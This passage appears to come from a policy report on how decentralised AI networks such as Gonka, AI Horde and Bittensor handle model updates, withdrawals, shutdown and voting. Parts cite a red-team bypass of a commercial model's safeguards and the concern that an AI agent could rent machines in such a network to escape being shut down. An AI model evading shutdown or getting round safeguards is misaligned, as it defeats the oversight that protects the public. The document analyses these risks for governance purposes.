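The nodes must exchange data throughout every step, so they cannot run independently for 20 minutes as in DiLoCo. Pluralis reduces the traffic by making the activations up to 100 times smaller, which it does by restricting them to a small set of possible patterns. Slow connections are also less of a problem for larger models, because doubling a model's width doubles the traffic between nodes but quadruples the computation, so the nodes spend a smaller share of their time waiting.

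According to Epoch AI, Pluralis has used split training to train a model with 8 billion weights, and another with 7.5 billion on a network of volunteers. These runs show that split training can work over the internet, but not that participants would be unable to put the full model together. At 16 bits per weight, a finished model of that size takes up about 16 GB, so it would fit on a single good graphics card.

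Toth and Oprisa (2026), in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, propose another way to avoid giving each worker the full model. Each group of layers gets its own learning target, so a node can train its group without waiting for corrections from the others. In a small test, the prediction error was 1.36, compared with about 1.32 for ordinary training. In a simulation of late updates, quality was almost unaffected when 86 per cent of updates arrived before the deadline, but the error rose from 1.91 to 2.29 when only 22 per cent did. A coordinator assembled the complete model in their shared test, so at least one party still had all the weights.

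#### Collecting the parts

An operator in a split network could try to collect all the parts by running many nodes. Suppose the network divides the model into ten parts, keeps r copies of each, and assigns nodes to parts at random. If one party owns a share a of the nodes, the chance that it holds at least one copy of every part is about

(1 − (1 − a)^r)^10

| Copies of each part | Chance that a party with 20% of nodes holds every part |
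|---|---|
| 5 | 2% |
| 10 | 32% |
| 20 | 89% |

The extra copies that keep a split model available also make it easier to steal. If operators can choose which layers to hold, as in Petals, ten nodes are enough to steal the whole model. Collecting the parts one after another is harder during training than afterward, because until training ends the weights keep changing and parts taken at different times may not fit together.

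The network also has to store backups, or it would lose part of the model whenever all the nodes holding the same layers failed. Anyone who can read a complete set of backups has the whole model. A network that promises that no single party can get the whole model would therefore also have to split the backups among different parties and make sure that no developer has access to all of them.

If the method works, a network could charge for access to its model, because nobody could offer the same model for free elsewhere. But operators would lose their strongest protection against decisions they dislike. A dissatisfied group could leave with its machines, but it would have only fragments of the model and couldn't continue on its own without every missing part. The group could still stop the original model by withdrawing every copy of one part, unless the network had a backup.

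## Refusing updates, withdrawing a model and shutting it down

Operators have some power even where they have no vote, because neither a vote nor a new pay formula changes the model files on their computers. They can serve only the models they like, keep an old version, switch off their machines, or leave together and start a fork.

### Volunteers who choose models and filters

AI Horde, a volunteer network that generates images and text, leaves many of these decisions to the people who own the machines. A central server keeps a queue of requests. Volunteers' computers, called workers, fetch jobs from the server, run them and send back the results. Workers earn points called kudos, which move their owners' requests up the queue. Owners can trade kudos but not sell them. AI Horde tells volunteers that they have no obligations and can stop whenever they want.

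AI Horde's *bridge_data_fields* describes a worker's settings. The owner can decide:

- which image models to load and which to skip
- whether to accept requests for sexual images, and whether to censor any that the model produces anyway
- which words in a prompt make the worker decline a job

Two owners can run the same model with different filters. If one worker declines a prompt, another can take the job, so an owner's filter limits what that machine produces but has little effect on what users can get. However, according to AI Horde's description of how a job runs, all generated images go through a check for illegal content, while the filter for sexual content runs only if the user asks for it.

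Volunteers have limited freedom to choose which models the network hosts. According to AI Horde's glossary, a worker may offer an image model only if it is on an approved list, which specifies the exact file and its digital fingerprint. Worker owners with a special role, given to trusted accounts, can offer other image models. Any worker can offer an unlisted text model, but earns substantially fewer kudos for doing so.

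According to AI Horde's *The HTTP Service and Where It Fits*, someone with permission proposes adding, changing or deleting an entry in the network's list of image models, and a different person approves it. Two people can therefore remove a model from the list for the whole network without a vote by volunteers. Workers fetch the list from a central server, or from a copy on the code-sharing site GitHub if that server is down.

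The network does little to push volunteers towards particular image models. A worker earns 2 kudos every ten minutes for each model it has loaded. That is 12 an hour, slightly more than the 10 it earns for one standard image. Gonka, by comparison, cuts an operator's weight by up to 15 per cent for ignoring an approved model.

All of this comes from AI Horde's own documents. The glossary includes a warning that it may be out of date. It also contains a stray apology for an "incomplete response", so a chatbot probably drafted part of it.

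### How much a refusal can stop

Suppose 50 operators each hold a whole copy of a model and 49 stop serving it. Users wait longer, but the model is still available because the last operator can run it alone. For the same reason, one operator can keep an old version running after everyone else has replaced it.

In split serving, one operator may be able to stop the model, but none can keep it running alone, so a model is easy to block. A model is hard to withdraw from a replica network because each operator can keep running its own copy.

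On the Ethereum blockchain, most operators refused to process certain transactions and a minority did not. In August 2022 the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) sanctioned Tornado Cash, a program on Ethereum that hides where payments come from. Many of the parties that produce Ethereum's blocks then began to leave out transactions involving it.

Ethereum's validators add blocks to the ledger and do not score anyone's work. Most buy finished blocks from specialised builders, through intermediaries called relays. Some relays refused to pass on sanctioned transactions. Three sources give similar figures for different things:

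| Source | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| *SoK: MEV Countermeasures* (2022) | Ethereum blocks that passed through one relay, Flashbots | nearly 80% |
| *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* (2023) | blocks sold through relays that came from relays claiming to comply with the sanctions | over 80% at first |
| *Tax Policy Handbook for Crypto Assets* (2024) | all Ethereum blocks, according to the tracking site mevwatch.info | 79% |

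The share of blocks from complying relays later fell. *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* also found that every relay that promised to comply let some sanctioned transactions through, so these figures somewhat overstate how many blocks excluded those transactions.

Even a refusal on this scale only delayed the transactions. If 80 per cent of blocks exclude a transaction and the rest accept it, it waits five blocks on average. Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, so the average wait is about a minute, compared with 12 seconds if every block accepted it. The chance that it is still waiting after 20 blocks, or four minutes, is about 1 per cent (0.8^20). If 99 per cent of blocks excluded it, the average wait would be only 20 minutes.

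A replica network would behave similarly if 80 per cent of its operators refused to run a model, but it would have more trouble clearing the backlog. A single Ethereum block can hold a backlog of delayed transactions, whereas the remaining AI operators would have only a fifth of the original capacity. If demand stayed the same, the queue would grow until users gave up.

### Leaving and forking

An operator that leaves a replica network keeps its copy of the weights but loses access to the network's users, and its tokens or points may lose their value.

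Leaving the official AI Horde is technically easy for volunteers. The central server's address is one of the worker's settings, and anyone can set up a separate Horde. But each Horde has its own workers, users and kudos, so a new one starts with none. The project's glossary lists the official Horde as the only public one. Volunteers may have no reason to leave, or may not expect users to follow them.

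#### Bitcoin's dispute of 2017

The threat of a fork can also force a decision. In 2017 Bitcoin's community disagreed about how to process more payments. Its developers had written SegWit, an upgrade that rearranges the data in each block, while opponents wanted larger blocks. *An Empirical Study on Governance in Bitcoin's Consensus Evolution* (2023) reconstructs the dispute from the ledger and the participants' messages:

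- The developers' plan required 95 per cent of recent blocks to carry a signal of support from the miners who produced them. Miners with just over 5 per cent of the computing power could therefore hold up the upgrade, and support stayed below the threshold.
- Anonymous developers released software that would reject every block without the signal from 1 August. It did not require any minimum level of support. Some of the main developers opposed it because it could split the network, and the main author of SegWit was among them.
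- Another group, SegWit2x, planned to make signalling compulsory once 80 per cent of blocks supported this. Its proposal reached the threshold on 20 July.
- Support for SegWit reached 95 per cent on 8 August. The upgrade took effect on 24 August, after a waiting period of 2,016 blocks, or about two weeks.
- Opponents launched a separate currency, Bitcoin Cash, at the beginning of August. They made its rules incompatible with SegWit so that the two ledgers could not merge again.

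Bitcoin Cash started 12 hours and 20 minutes after the 1 August deadline. Until then, miners already using its software wasted electricity on blocks that the majority rejected. SegWit2x had also planned to enlarge Bitcoin's blocks later, but failed to.

The deadline put pressure on miners because a miner earns nothing for a block that the rest of the network rejects. The economic weight of those who reject it matters more than their number. *Quantifying Bitcoin Network Resilience Through Critical Scenario Discovery* (2026) explains that exchanges, payment companies and large merchants determine which version the market treats as Bitcoin, while individual users who run nodes have little economic weight.

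An AI network can tolerate more disagreement than Bitcoin. Bitcoin's nodes need one shared history of payments, so they cannot follow incompatible rules for long without splitting. Nodes that run AI models don't need to agree, so half could serve an old version while the other half serve a new one.

Payment is the main pressure on operators to update. If validators check answers against the new version's, an operator that keeps the old version fails the checks and loses income. It then has to update, work without pay, or create a fork by finding others who will recognise the old version and pay for it.

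### From discovering a flaw to correcting the last node

Operators can safely postpone many updates, such as one that only makes a model faster. A safety correction is different, because every node that keeps the old version remains a way around it. Suppose a researcher discovers that a certain phrase makes a model give instructions for a dangerous attack. The correction has to pass through six steps:

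1. The researcher tells someone who can fix the flaw. If a public vote has to approve the fix, its text may also tell attackers about the flaw while the vote is still open.
2. Someone prepares the correction. A new instruction or filter may take only hours, but an operator can remove it. Retraining the model takes longer, and in a network that uses other developers' models, the original developer may have to do it.
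3. Whoever has authority over the network's models approves the exact version, with a digital fingerprint that identifies it.
4. Operators download it. A model with 671 billion weights at 8 bits each is 671 GB, which takes about an hour and a half at 1 Gbit/s and 15 hours at 100 Mbit/s. A 1 GB filter takes between 8 and 80 seconds.
5. Operators check the fingerprint and start using the new version.
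6. The network stops sending requests to the old version and stops paying for it.

Adoption can take much longer than the download if operators choose when to update. Suppose a fifth of the operators still on the old version update each day and the router picks nodes at random. The last column shows the chance that someone who sends 20 requests will reach the old version at least once.

| Days since release | Operators still on the old version | Chance of reaching it in 20 requests |
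|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | almost 100% |
| 5 | 33% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 11% | 90% |
| 20 | 1% | 21% |

After ten days, an ordinary user gets the corrected model about nine times out of ten, but an attacker can keep sending requests until one reaches a node with the old version. If users can choose their node, the attacker needs only one operator who still runs the old version. Routers could reduce this risk by sending requests only to nodes that have updated.

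The network also needs to know which nodes have updated. *An Empirical Study on Governance in Bitcoin's Consensus Evolution* reports that Bitcoin's miners signalled in 2015 that they would enforce a new rule, but about half of the network's mining power was not fully checking blocks, and several large miners lost more than $50,000 in income. An AI network should therefore test its nodes rather than rely on their declarations. Activation fingerprints would work well for this if the old and new weights differ enough.

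Removal is the hardest step to confirm. A validator can confirm that a node used the new model for a particular request, but not that its operator deleted the old one. "Withdrawing" a model from a network therefore means the network no longer lists it, sends it requests or pays for it, though copies may still exist on operators' disks.

### Automatic updates

Gonka avoids slow adoption of its request-handling software, DevShard, by installing new versions automatically. Gonka's announcements describe how this worked for version 4.2 in October 2026. After operators voted to approve it, a program on their machines downloaded it, checked its fingerprint against the one on the ledger and started it. The same vote removed version 5 from the approved list.

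This applies only to software around the model. Operators decide which models to load, so correcting a model's weights would depend on their cooperation or on a change in their pay. A filter built into DevShard could reach every machine much faster.

But a bad version would spread just as quickly. The fingerprint confirms that each machine received the version operators approved, but it does not show that the version is safe. Under Gonka's ordinary voting rules, just over 12.5 per cent of all voting power can be enough to approve a proposal when turnout is low. A small group could therefore install software on machines whose owners did not vote. Because DevShard handles requests, a malicious version could presumably copy users' prompts or send them elsewhere.

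Faults have already spread through an approved version on Gonka. Version 5 was using up database connections and taking nodes down, so operators approved version 5.0.2 in September 2026. Less than three weeks later, they removed version 5 from the list of approved versions. Gonka did not report how many nodes the fault had affected.

The vote can also delay an urgent correction, even when installation is automatic. Gonka's October upgrade missed the quorum in its first vote, which moved its planned start from 2 October to 8 October.

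Installing an update on a small share of machines first can limit the damage if it is faulty. If 5 per cent of nodes run it for a day and it crashes them, the other 95 per cent keep working. Gonka also lets two versions run side by side. When version 4.2 arrived, version 4.1 stayed on the approved list, so the operators of gateways, which pass users' requests to the nodes, could switch later. This is sensible for ordinary updates, but when an update corrects a safety flaw, the flawed version stays available. The network would have to decide whether a faulty correction or the uncorrected flaw was more dangerous.

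### Recalling a model from one company

A single provider can withdraw its models quickly, as the AI company Anthropic did in June 2026 when the US government forced it to withdraw two. Anthropic had released one of them, Fable 5, for general use on 9 June. The other, Mythos 5, was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and was available only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

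Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company received an order at 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June to suspend access to two models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The next day, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

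According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic responded with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks such requests. The company reports that the classifier stops the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

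Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved this on 26 June. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 on 1 July with the new classifier in place for every user. Access through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services had to be restored separately. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

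In a network of open-weight copies, the same order would have to reach every operator, and the developer could not switch off any of their copies. The table compares how a withdrawal would work.

| | Anthropic | Gonka | AI Horde, image models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can withdraw a model | the company, on its own or under a government order | operators, by vote | two people with the right permissions |
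| Time needed for the decision | hours in June 2026 | 12 or 48 hours if the vote reaches its quorum | no fixed period |
| Who still has the weights | the company | any operator that kept a copy | any volunteer that kept a copy |
| How a new filter reaches users | the company installs it centrally | through approved software, or when operators change their settings | through central checks, or when volunteers update |

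The speed of a central recall is an advantage only if the reason for it is sound. Anthropic complied but objected that the order had interrupted a service used by hundreds of millions of people over a narrow weakness. It said the letter gave no details of the security concern. In Anthropic's tests, several other models could reproduce everything in Amazon's report. One was Kimi K2.7, from the same family as a model that Gonka had served. If this is right, the recall did little to keep these abilities from attackers. But Anthropic had a commercial interest in that conclusion, and the government has not published a detailed case for its decision.

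### Whether a network has an off-switch

Kryś and colleagues argue that decentralised networks could make it impossible to shut down a dangerous model. Governments might need to do so if people misuse the model or if it pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Publicly released weights already make shutting down a model harder. But running a large model for many users requires expensive chips, which are mostly in large data centres, so governments can still intervene there.

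A true peer-to-peer network could remove that remaining point of control. Its members would pool their chips, divide the work among themselves and replace any machine that failed. There would be no obvious organisation to order to stop, and removing any one machine would not end the service. Kryś and colleagues note that developers of decentralised AI recognise this problem but have no clear solution. They add that it is worse for AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, and such an agent might in principle itself rent machines in a network.

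The argument is strongest for a network without any coordinator, but most existing networks have one. AI Horde has a central server, Bittensor has administrator keys, and Gonka has a list of approved software. Petals comes closer, because it has no central router or directory. A government that wants to stop a model can still target the hardware, the gateways, the developers or the payments.

#### Hardware

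Kryś and colleagues acknowledge that large models still require scarce chips. New training methods let people train a model on chips in different places but don't reduce the number of chips they need, so export controls on chips remain useful.

An operator that serves a copy of DeepSeek-R1 on sixteen H100 GPUs needs a server room or a contract with a data centre. If 30 operators do this, a government that wants to shut the model down has to find 30 installations, some of them abroad. Closing 27 would cut capacity by 90 per cent, but the remaining three could still answer requests, and any of them could give the weights to new operators.

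Scarce hardware doesn't stop people from running small models. A model with 8 billion weights fits on one good graphics card, and nobody could find every computer that has a copy. As small models become more capable, scarce hardware will protect against fewer dangerous uses.

#### Gateways

AI Horde's workers connect to a central server and never accept incoming connections. If the server stops, users cannot reach the workers, even though the workers still have their models. Whoever controls the server can therefore shut down the public service immediately. Volunteers could later connect their workers to a new server, but someone would have to set it up and users would have to find it.

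A gateway can stop a service only if users have no practical way around it. On Ethereum, a few relays handled most blocks, so their compliance had a large effect at first. Transactions still got through because some relays refused to comply and validators could produce blocks without a relay.

#### Developers and payments

Developers can stop maintaining the software, remove a model from official lists or publish a warning. They can make an old version inconvenient to use, and over time less secure, but they cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

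If exchanges stop trading a network's token, operators who run machines as a business may no longer earn enough to cover rent and electricity. This would put pressure on Gonka's operators, but not on AI Horde's volunteers, who earn no money.

Tornado Cash suggests that legal pressure can drive users away from a service that nobody can switch off. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (2025) tracked the service's deposits, withdrawals, balances and new users on three blockchains from January 2020 to June 2025. Use dropped sharply after the 2022 sanctions, and the pools for large payments emptied first. Use did not recover after the US lifted the sanctions in March 2025, although the program had kept running throughout.

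An AI model might keep its users more easily than Tornado Cash. Tornado Cash hides each payment among the others, so every user who leaves makes it less useful to the rest. A model's answers don't depend on how many people use it. Legal pressure would probably drive away businesses and casual users, but a determined attacker needs only one working copy of the model.

These replies make it likely that a government could greatly reduce a large public service, but they do not show that it could remove a model with public weights from every computer. A useful shutdown plan therefore has to specify whether the goal is to stop the main service, stop all large-scale use or eliminate every copy, because eliminating every copy is probably impossible once the weights are public.

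### Emergency powers

An emergency power lets a few people act before a vote or without one. Bitcoin's community improvised such a power in March 2013, when a new version of its software accidentally split the network. Nodes running the new version accepted a block that older nodes rejected, which left Bitcoin with two conflicting histories.

A few developers and the operators of two mining pools discussed the problem in an online chat. One pool operator said he could return most of the network's computing power to the older version by himself, but wanted confirmation first. The developers agreed, and the pools went back to the older version. This worked because both versions accepted the older version's chain once it became the longer one. Asking everyone to upgrade would have caused long outages, since many users, including the largest exchange, still ran the older version.

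*An Empirical Study on Governance in Bitcoin's Consensus Evolution* observes that concentration among developers and mining pools helped speed up the decision. The same few people could also have used their position to force through a change that others opposed.

Many networks give emergency powers to several key holders and require some of them to agree. Suppose there are five, each reachable at short notice 80 per cent of the time. Each also has a 2 per cent chance of being dishonest or having a stolen key. The number of signatures required affects both risks:

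| Signatures required | Chance that enough holders are reachable | Chance that dishonest or stolen keys are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | over 99.9% | 9.6% |
| 2 of 5 | 99.3% | 0.4% |
| 3 of 5 | 94% | 0.008% |
| 5 of 5 | 33% | almost zero |

Requiring three signatures looks like a good compromise when the key holders are independent, which is the assumption behind these figures. If they all work for the same organisation, as Bittensor's three key holders do, one manager or government order may be able to direct them all.

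What the key holders can do matters as much as how many must agree. If they can only pause a model, the worst abuse is an outage, but if they can install new software, they can change how every node behaves. A network can therefore let a few key holders pause a model quickly but require a slower decision by more people to install new software.

Emergency powers over individual operators are easier to abuse because fewer people notice. AI Horde's moderators can suspend a suspicious worker, and its owner cannot reverse the suspension. They can also "pause" a worker, which then receives fake jobs that look real. This prevents an attacker from learning that the attack has been detected, but an innocent volunteer might not know there is anything to appeal against. Only administrators can appoint moderators or change kudos balances. Publishing a record of suspensions and pauses after a short delay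 would let others check these decisions without immediately warning an attacker.

Many people would also want an emergency measure to expire unless a vote extends it, so that key holders cannot turn a temporary pause into permanent censorship. But if a pause on a dangerous model lasts 72 hours and the vote to extend it misses the quorum because turnout is low, the model returns even if every vote cast was to keep it off. Gonka needed about eight days and two votes to approve its October upgrade. A network with similar turnout would need a longer pause or a lower quorum for extending one, and either would give the people who control the pause more power.

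## Who should decide, and about what

Gonka gives votes to people who run machines, while on Bittensor influence comes mainly from stake and administrator keys. Both make influence expensive. That expense protects a network from fake accounts, but it doesn't justify letting the people who can afford it decide how an AI model treats everyone else.

### The case for operators

Many decisions cost operators money. If a network replaces a small model with a large one, users get better answers, but each operator has to buy or rent more GPUs. If only users could vote, they might keep choosing models that operators can't afford to run, until the operators left. Operators also know what their machines can do, which most users have no reason to learn.

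A network can require operators to lock up a deposit, but an anonymous user has nothing to confiscate. However, networks normally confiscate deposits for breaking the rules, for instance by returning wrong answers, so an operator who votes for a harmful rule and then follows it keeps the whole deposit. Operators' machines are also weak security, because a GPU can serve another network or an ordinary cloud customer the next day. An operator who helps ruin a network loses income and perhaps the value of its tokens, but keeps most of what it spent on hardware. An operator who rents machines has even less at risk.

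The political argument for decentralised networks is that they prevent a single company from controlling AI. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who founded SingularityNET, a blockchain-based marketplace for AI services, has argued this for years. He expects artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can learn and reason across as wide a range of tasks as people can, to surpass humans. He argues that if one company or government controls it, it will serve that party's narrow aims. He complains that people now use AI mostly for selling, spying, killing and gambling. He would like general AI to develop as the internet and the Linux operating system did, with many contributors and no owner. People could then use it for medicine, education and science, and he thinks AI that develops through such work is more likely to treat people well.

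Goertzel's argument supports dividing control among many parties, but it doesn't show that those parties should be machine owners. Thirty data-centre companies could run a network that no single company controls and still choose whatever model earns the most. He also has a financial interest in decentralised AI, since SingularityNET issued its own token.

Networks that promise shared control don't always provide it. *Who actually governs the platform layer* (July 2026), from the decentralised AI newsletter Own Your Mind, rated four networks on how widely they share decisions. Morpheus got 12 points out of 20, NEAR 11, Bittensor 9 and Intelligent Internet 2. The ratings are the judgement of one publisher, which holds the tokens of the two networks it rated highest. Its examples are more informative than the scores. In October 2025, NEAR halved the rate at which it issues new tokens, although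 the community vote on the cut had missed its required threshold. At Intelligent Internet, a single company director makes every decision.

### The case against operators

On Gonka, users who don't run machines have no vote, and neither do people who never use the network but may be harmed by what others do with it. Suppose a change would earn operators an extra $50,000 a month and help criminals defraud strangers of $1 million. Only the $50,000 directly affects the operators as voters. They may still reject the change out of decency or fear of the law, but the voting system doesn't make them consider the victims.

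Allen and colleagues observe that AI companies have tried new forms of corporate governance meant to serve the public, but that these gave way when large stakeholders who control essential resources such as compute pressed for profit. A small operator has much less leverage than a cloud company, but compute-weighted voting would give suppliers of compute formal control over decisions that they can now influence only through bargaining.

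Voting power also increases with wealth. An investor with 100 servers who never uses the model outvotes someone with one server who depends on it every day.

### Buterin's critique of token voting

Buterin's essay collection *Proof of Stake* (2022) includes an August 2021 piece against coin voting, in which people vote in proportion to the tokens they hold. He accepts that networks need some way to agree on upgrades and pay for shared work. But he thinks coin voting gives power to a single group, whose main common interest is the price of the coin. Small holders have so little effect on the result that it isn't worth their time to study a proposal, while a few wealthy holders can easily coordinate.

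He worries about inequality when it concentrates control, because a few holders can then decide for everyone. Unequal holdings partly reflect unequal interest. Someone with $15 in a cryptocurrency is usually a dabbler rather than a poor person, and the same may be true of a hobbyist with one graphics card.

#### The arithmetic of a bribe

His main objection is that attackers can buy votes cheaply. Imagine 1,000 voters and a proposal that would cost each of them an amount D. One person's vote has a probability p of deciding the result, and an attacker offers a bribe B. A selfish voter takes the bribe if

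B > D × p

Taking it harms the group as a whole as long as

B < 1,000 × D × p

If D is $100 and p is 1 per cent, the voter expects to lose only $1 by voting for the attacker, so a bribe of $2 is enough. That vote costs the other 999 voters an expected $999 in total. An attacker who bribes 501 people this way spends $1,002 on a decision that costs the group $100,000.

Few people would openly sell their vote, but they may do so without noticing when they lend out their tokens. Buterin points out that an attacker can borrow tokens, vote with them and return them, leaving the lender with the loss if the vote destroys the token's value. Some exchanges have also voted with coins that customers had deposited. Making voters lock up tokens before a vote only slows this down, since a contract or an exchange can hold the locked tokens and issue tradable substitutes.

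Secret ballots may not solve the problem either. Hacking Distributed's *On-Chain Vote Buying and the Rise of Dark DAOs* (2018) presents a working vote-buying attack on CarbonVote, an Ethereum voting system. (A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a group that manages software or money through votes on a ledger.) The article also describes how a cartel could buy votes through trusted hardware. Potentially nobody, not even the cartel's founder, could find out how many people had joined or how much money they had pledged.

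Buterin admitted in 2021 that outright bribery was much rarer than this reasoning would suggest. He attributed this to community spirit, to large holders with long-term relationships who are hard to bribe, and to immature markets for borrowing governance tokens. He expected all three protections to weaken. His case so far rests more on incentives than on a record of many attacks.

#### Whether machines solve the problem

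Compute-weighted voting removes some of these weaknesses. An attacker can't get votes by borrowing tokens, but can still rent machines and vote without a lasting interest in the network. An attacker can also buy an operator's vote directly, and the calculation behind the bribe is the same as in token voting.

As one remedy, Buterin suggests giving votes for "proof of participation", which could include useful work for the network. He adds that the basis for votes has to stay outside the market, or people will sell it to the highest bidder. Compute-weighted voting would fail this condition because GPU time is for sale everywhere. A network could instead count contributors, regardless of how many machines they own, but somebody would have to judge what counts as a contribution.

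Another remedy is one vote per person, which requires a way to verify that each account belongs to a different person. Buterin also suggests limiting what votes can change, delaying when decisions take effect so that people can leave first, and making voters liable for extreme decisions. After a successful attack, the community could start a fork that deletes the tokens used to vote for it. A fork can't destroy an operator's GPUs, so a compute network would need to hold a large deposit from each operator that it could destroy instead.

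#### Replies

Some critics think Buterin expects too much from voting. ForkLog reported in 2022 that some commentators considered concentrated decision-making inevitable and universal participation unrealistic. Others objected to his suggestion that people who hold governance tokens want to rule. Their point about motives is fair, but it doesn't address bribery, which works best on holders who don't care about governing.

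When he recommended Buterin's *Moving beyond coin voting governance* (2021), the investor Balaji Srinivasan argued that investment is one component of governance but that capital probably won't be the only way to take part. He expected networks of personal trust to matter too. In *The problem with voting*, a reply to an earlier debate that also involved Buterin, Asparouhova asked why every supposedly new form of governance relied on voting, and began to sketch systems without it. Letting each user choose a model is one way to govern without voting.

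Buterin has kept his view. The Block's *Vitalik Buterin calls for 'different and better' DAOs beyond token-holder voting* (2026) reports that he called token voting inefficient and easy to capture. Crypto News Navigator's *Vitalik backs anonymous voting for Ethereum* reports that he proposed a two-step process in February 2026. People would first bet on outcomes in something like a prediction market, where they would lose money on bad forecasts. A group of anonymous voters, whose votes don't depend on money, would then decide what outcomes the system should aim for.

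### Matching decisions to people

That division between forecasting results and choosing aims is useful for AI models because many decisions about them involve both. Allen and colleagues examine which parts of AI development suit community control. They consider low-level architecture, such as the number of layers, a technical matter, but think decisions about values and acceptable behaviour benefit from input by many kinds of people. Training data falls in between. Nobody can meaningfully vote on trillions of words of web text, so public input is more useful for the smaller sets of examples used later to shape a model's behaviour.

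Evaluation mixes the two as well. Suppose a network tests whether a new model helps people break into computers. Engineers can design 1,000 test requests and count how many the model answers. But whether to release a model that answers 10 of them depends on how much risk people will accept for a more useful model.

Commons theory helps identify who should take part. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) builds on the work of the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users had governed successfully, some for centuries. She found that lasting arrangements tend to share eight features, including clear membership, monitoring, penalties that grow with the offence, cheap ways to settle disputes and, most importantly here, a say in the rules for most of the people affected by them.

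Garrido-Merchán's taxonomy combines these eight features with five layers of AI resources: data, compute, models, knowledge and evaluation, and energy. A network can therefore score well on one layer and badly on another. Gonka has several of Ostrom's features on the compute layer, because its operators have defined membership, check one another's work and vote on the rules for their machines. On the model layer, the operators' choices affect users, who have no vote.

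The comparison is limited because Ostrom's fishers both used the fishery and looked after it. In an AI network, operators maintain the machines, users ask the questions, and someone outside the network may be harmed. Giving every member a vote would still leave out an outsider whose computer a user attacks.

The table applies these arguments to the five decisions of model direction. The last column is a judgement that follows from the first two.

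| Decision | Knowledge it needs | Who bears the result | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models to offer | hardware needs and test results | operators, users and outsiders | operators and users, within limits on risk to outsiders |
| Configuration | technical for precision, mostly values for instructions and filters | mainly users, but also outsiders when a filter prevents harm | engineers for precision, users for style, a wider public for protective filters |
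| Capacity for each model | demand and the cost of machines | operators through income, users through waiting times | operators, guided by demand |
| Training | technical for architecture, values for desired behaviour | everyone who uses or is affected by the weights | developers for architecture, a wider public for behaviour |
| Whether updates and withdrawals take effect | evidence about the flaw, often at short notice | users who lose the service, outsiders at risk if it continues | a small team for a short pause, a wider body for a lasting decision |

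Operators have a good claim to decide on capacity, where they have the knowledge and bear much of the cost. Their claim is weakest for protective filters, which cost them money and mostly benefit other people.

### Four alternatives and one safety filter

Suppose a network serves a model that writes code, and someone proposes removing the filter that blocks requests for help with breaking into computers. The filter uses 4 per cent of the network's computing capacity and wrongly blocks one in 100 harmless programming questions.

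Removing the filter would let operators do about 4 per cent more paid work and spare programmers some pointless refusals, but it would also give attackers more help. If only operators vote, they can approve the removal without asking programmers or potential victims. They could also vote to keep a bad filter that programmers rightly hate, if they fear bad publicity more than they value the extra income.

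The four alternatives differ in who decides and in what makes operators comply.

| Arrangement | Who decides | On what | What binds operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chartered consortium | member organisations | models, instructions, filters and admission of hosts | contracts and control of routing |
| Separate chambers | operators and users, counted separately | changes that affect both groups | pay, checks and approved software |
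| Representative panel | a cross-section of the public | principles and acceptable risks | nothing, unless the network's rules give the panel's decision force |
| Individual choice | each user | that user's own model and settings | competition for users |

#### A chartered consortium

In a consortium, organisations agree to contribute machines under a written charter that sets out their rights and duties. The Public AI Inference Utility is close to a consortium. Public AI's *About the Inference Utility* (2025) describes it as a public service for models built by national institutions, including Apertus from Switzerland and SEA-LION from Singapore. The service runs on clusters donated by national and industry partners, and a router can send a user's request to a different country. Public AI reported more than 15,000 users in its first week and six partners in five countries.

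The project uses shared hardware, but there is less evidence that it shares decisions. According to Public AI's *About us*, it is a non-profit project financially sponsored by Metagov, with funding from Mozilla, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Cultural Innovation. Public AI promises "public governance" and describes its funding, choice of models and operating principles as open. It also offers separate standing instructions for Switzerland and Singapore, and invites people to decide on them as a community. It does not seem to have published a charter, a list of voting members or rules for counting votes, so outsiders can't tell who would win a disagreement.

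AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, lists Bedrock Guardrails, its own filtering service, as part of the Utility's system. The Utility's team could presumably remove that filter without asking any user. Under a proper charter, the members would vote on the change, perhaps with a three-quarters majority required to remove a protection. The charter would also have to state whether the result applies on every partner's cluster. Otherwise, the router might send the same question to a filtered machine one day and an unfiltered one the next.

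Contracts can bind known organisations much better than anonymous operators. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends contractual safeguards on data and weights, transparent eligibility rules and independent review for public computing facilities. *DICOMPUTE* (2026) points out that sovereignty depends on who holds the keys, where the software and model come from, and whether controls are enforceable, as well as on where the servers are. A Swiss university with a server in Zurich would have little control over the filter if a foreign company held the only key to change it.

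A consortium of ministries, universities and cloud companies may care more about public harm than anonymous operators do, but its weakness is that users have a say only if the charter gives them one.

#### Separate chambers for operators and users

A network can count operators and users separately and require a majority in each. CasperLabs' *Vitalik Bituren's Theories on Governance* describes a broader proposal by Buterin, "multifactorial consensus", which weighs the project's roadmap, agreement among the main developers, votes by coin holders and votes by users. No single group's vote decides the outcome. Bittensor's planned review groups also divide power, but they represent large stakers and subnet owners, not users.

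With two chambers, operators couldn't remove the filter just to save 4 per cent of their capacity. They would have to persuade users that the wrongful refusals are worse than the risk. Users who write code might agree readily, because the refusals affect them and most of the attacks harm other people. Requiring a majority in each chamber therefore protects users from operators, but it doesn't protect people outside the network from either group.

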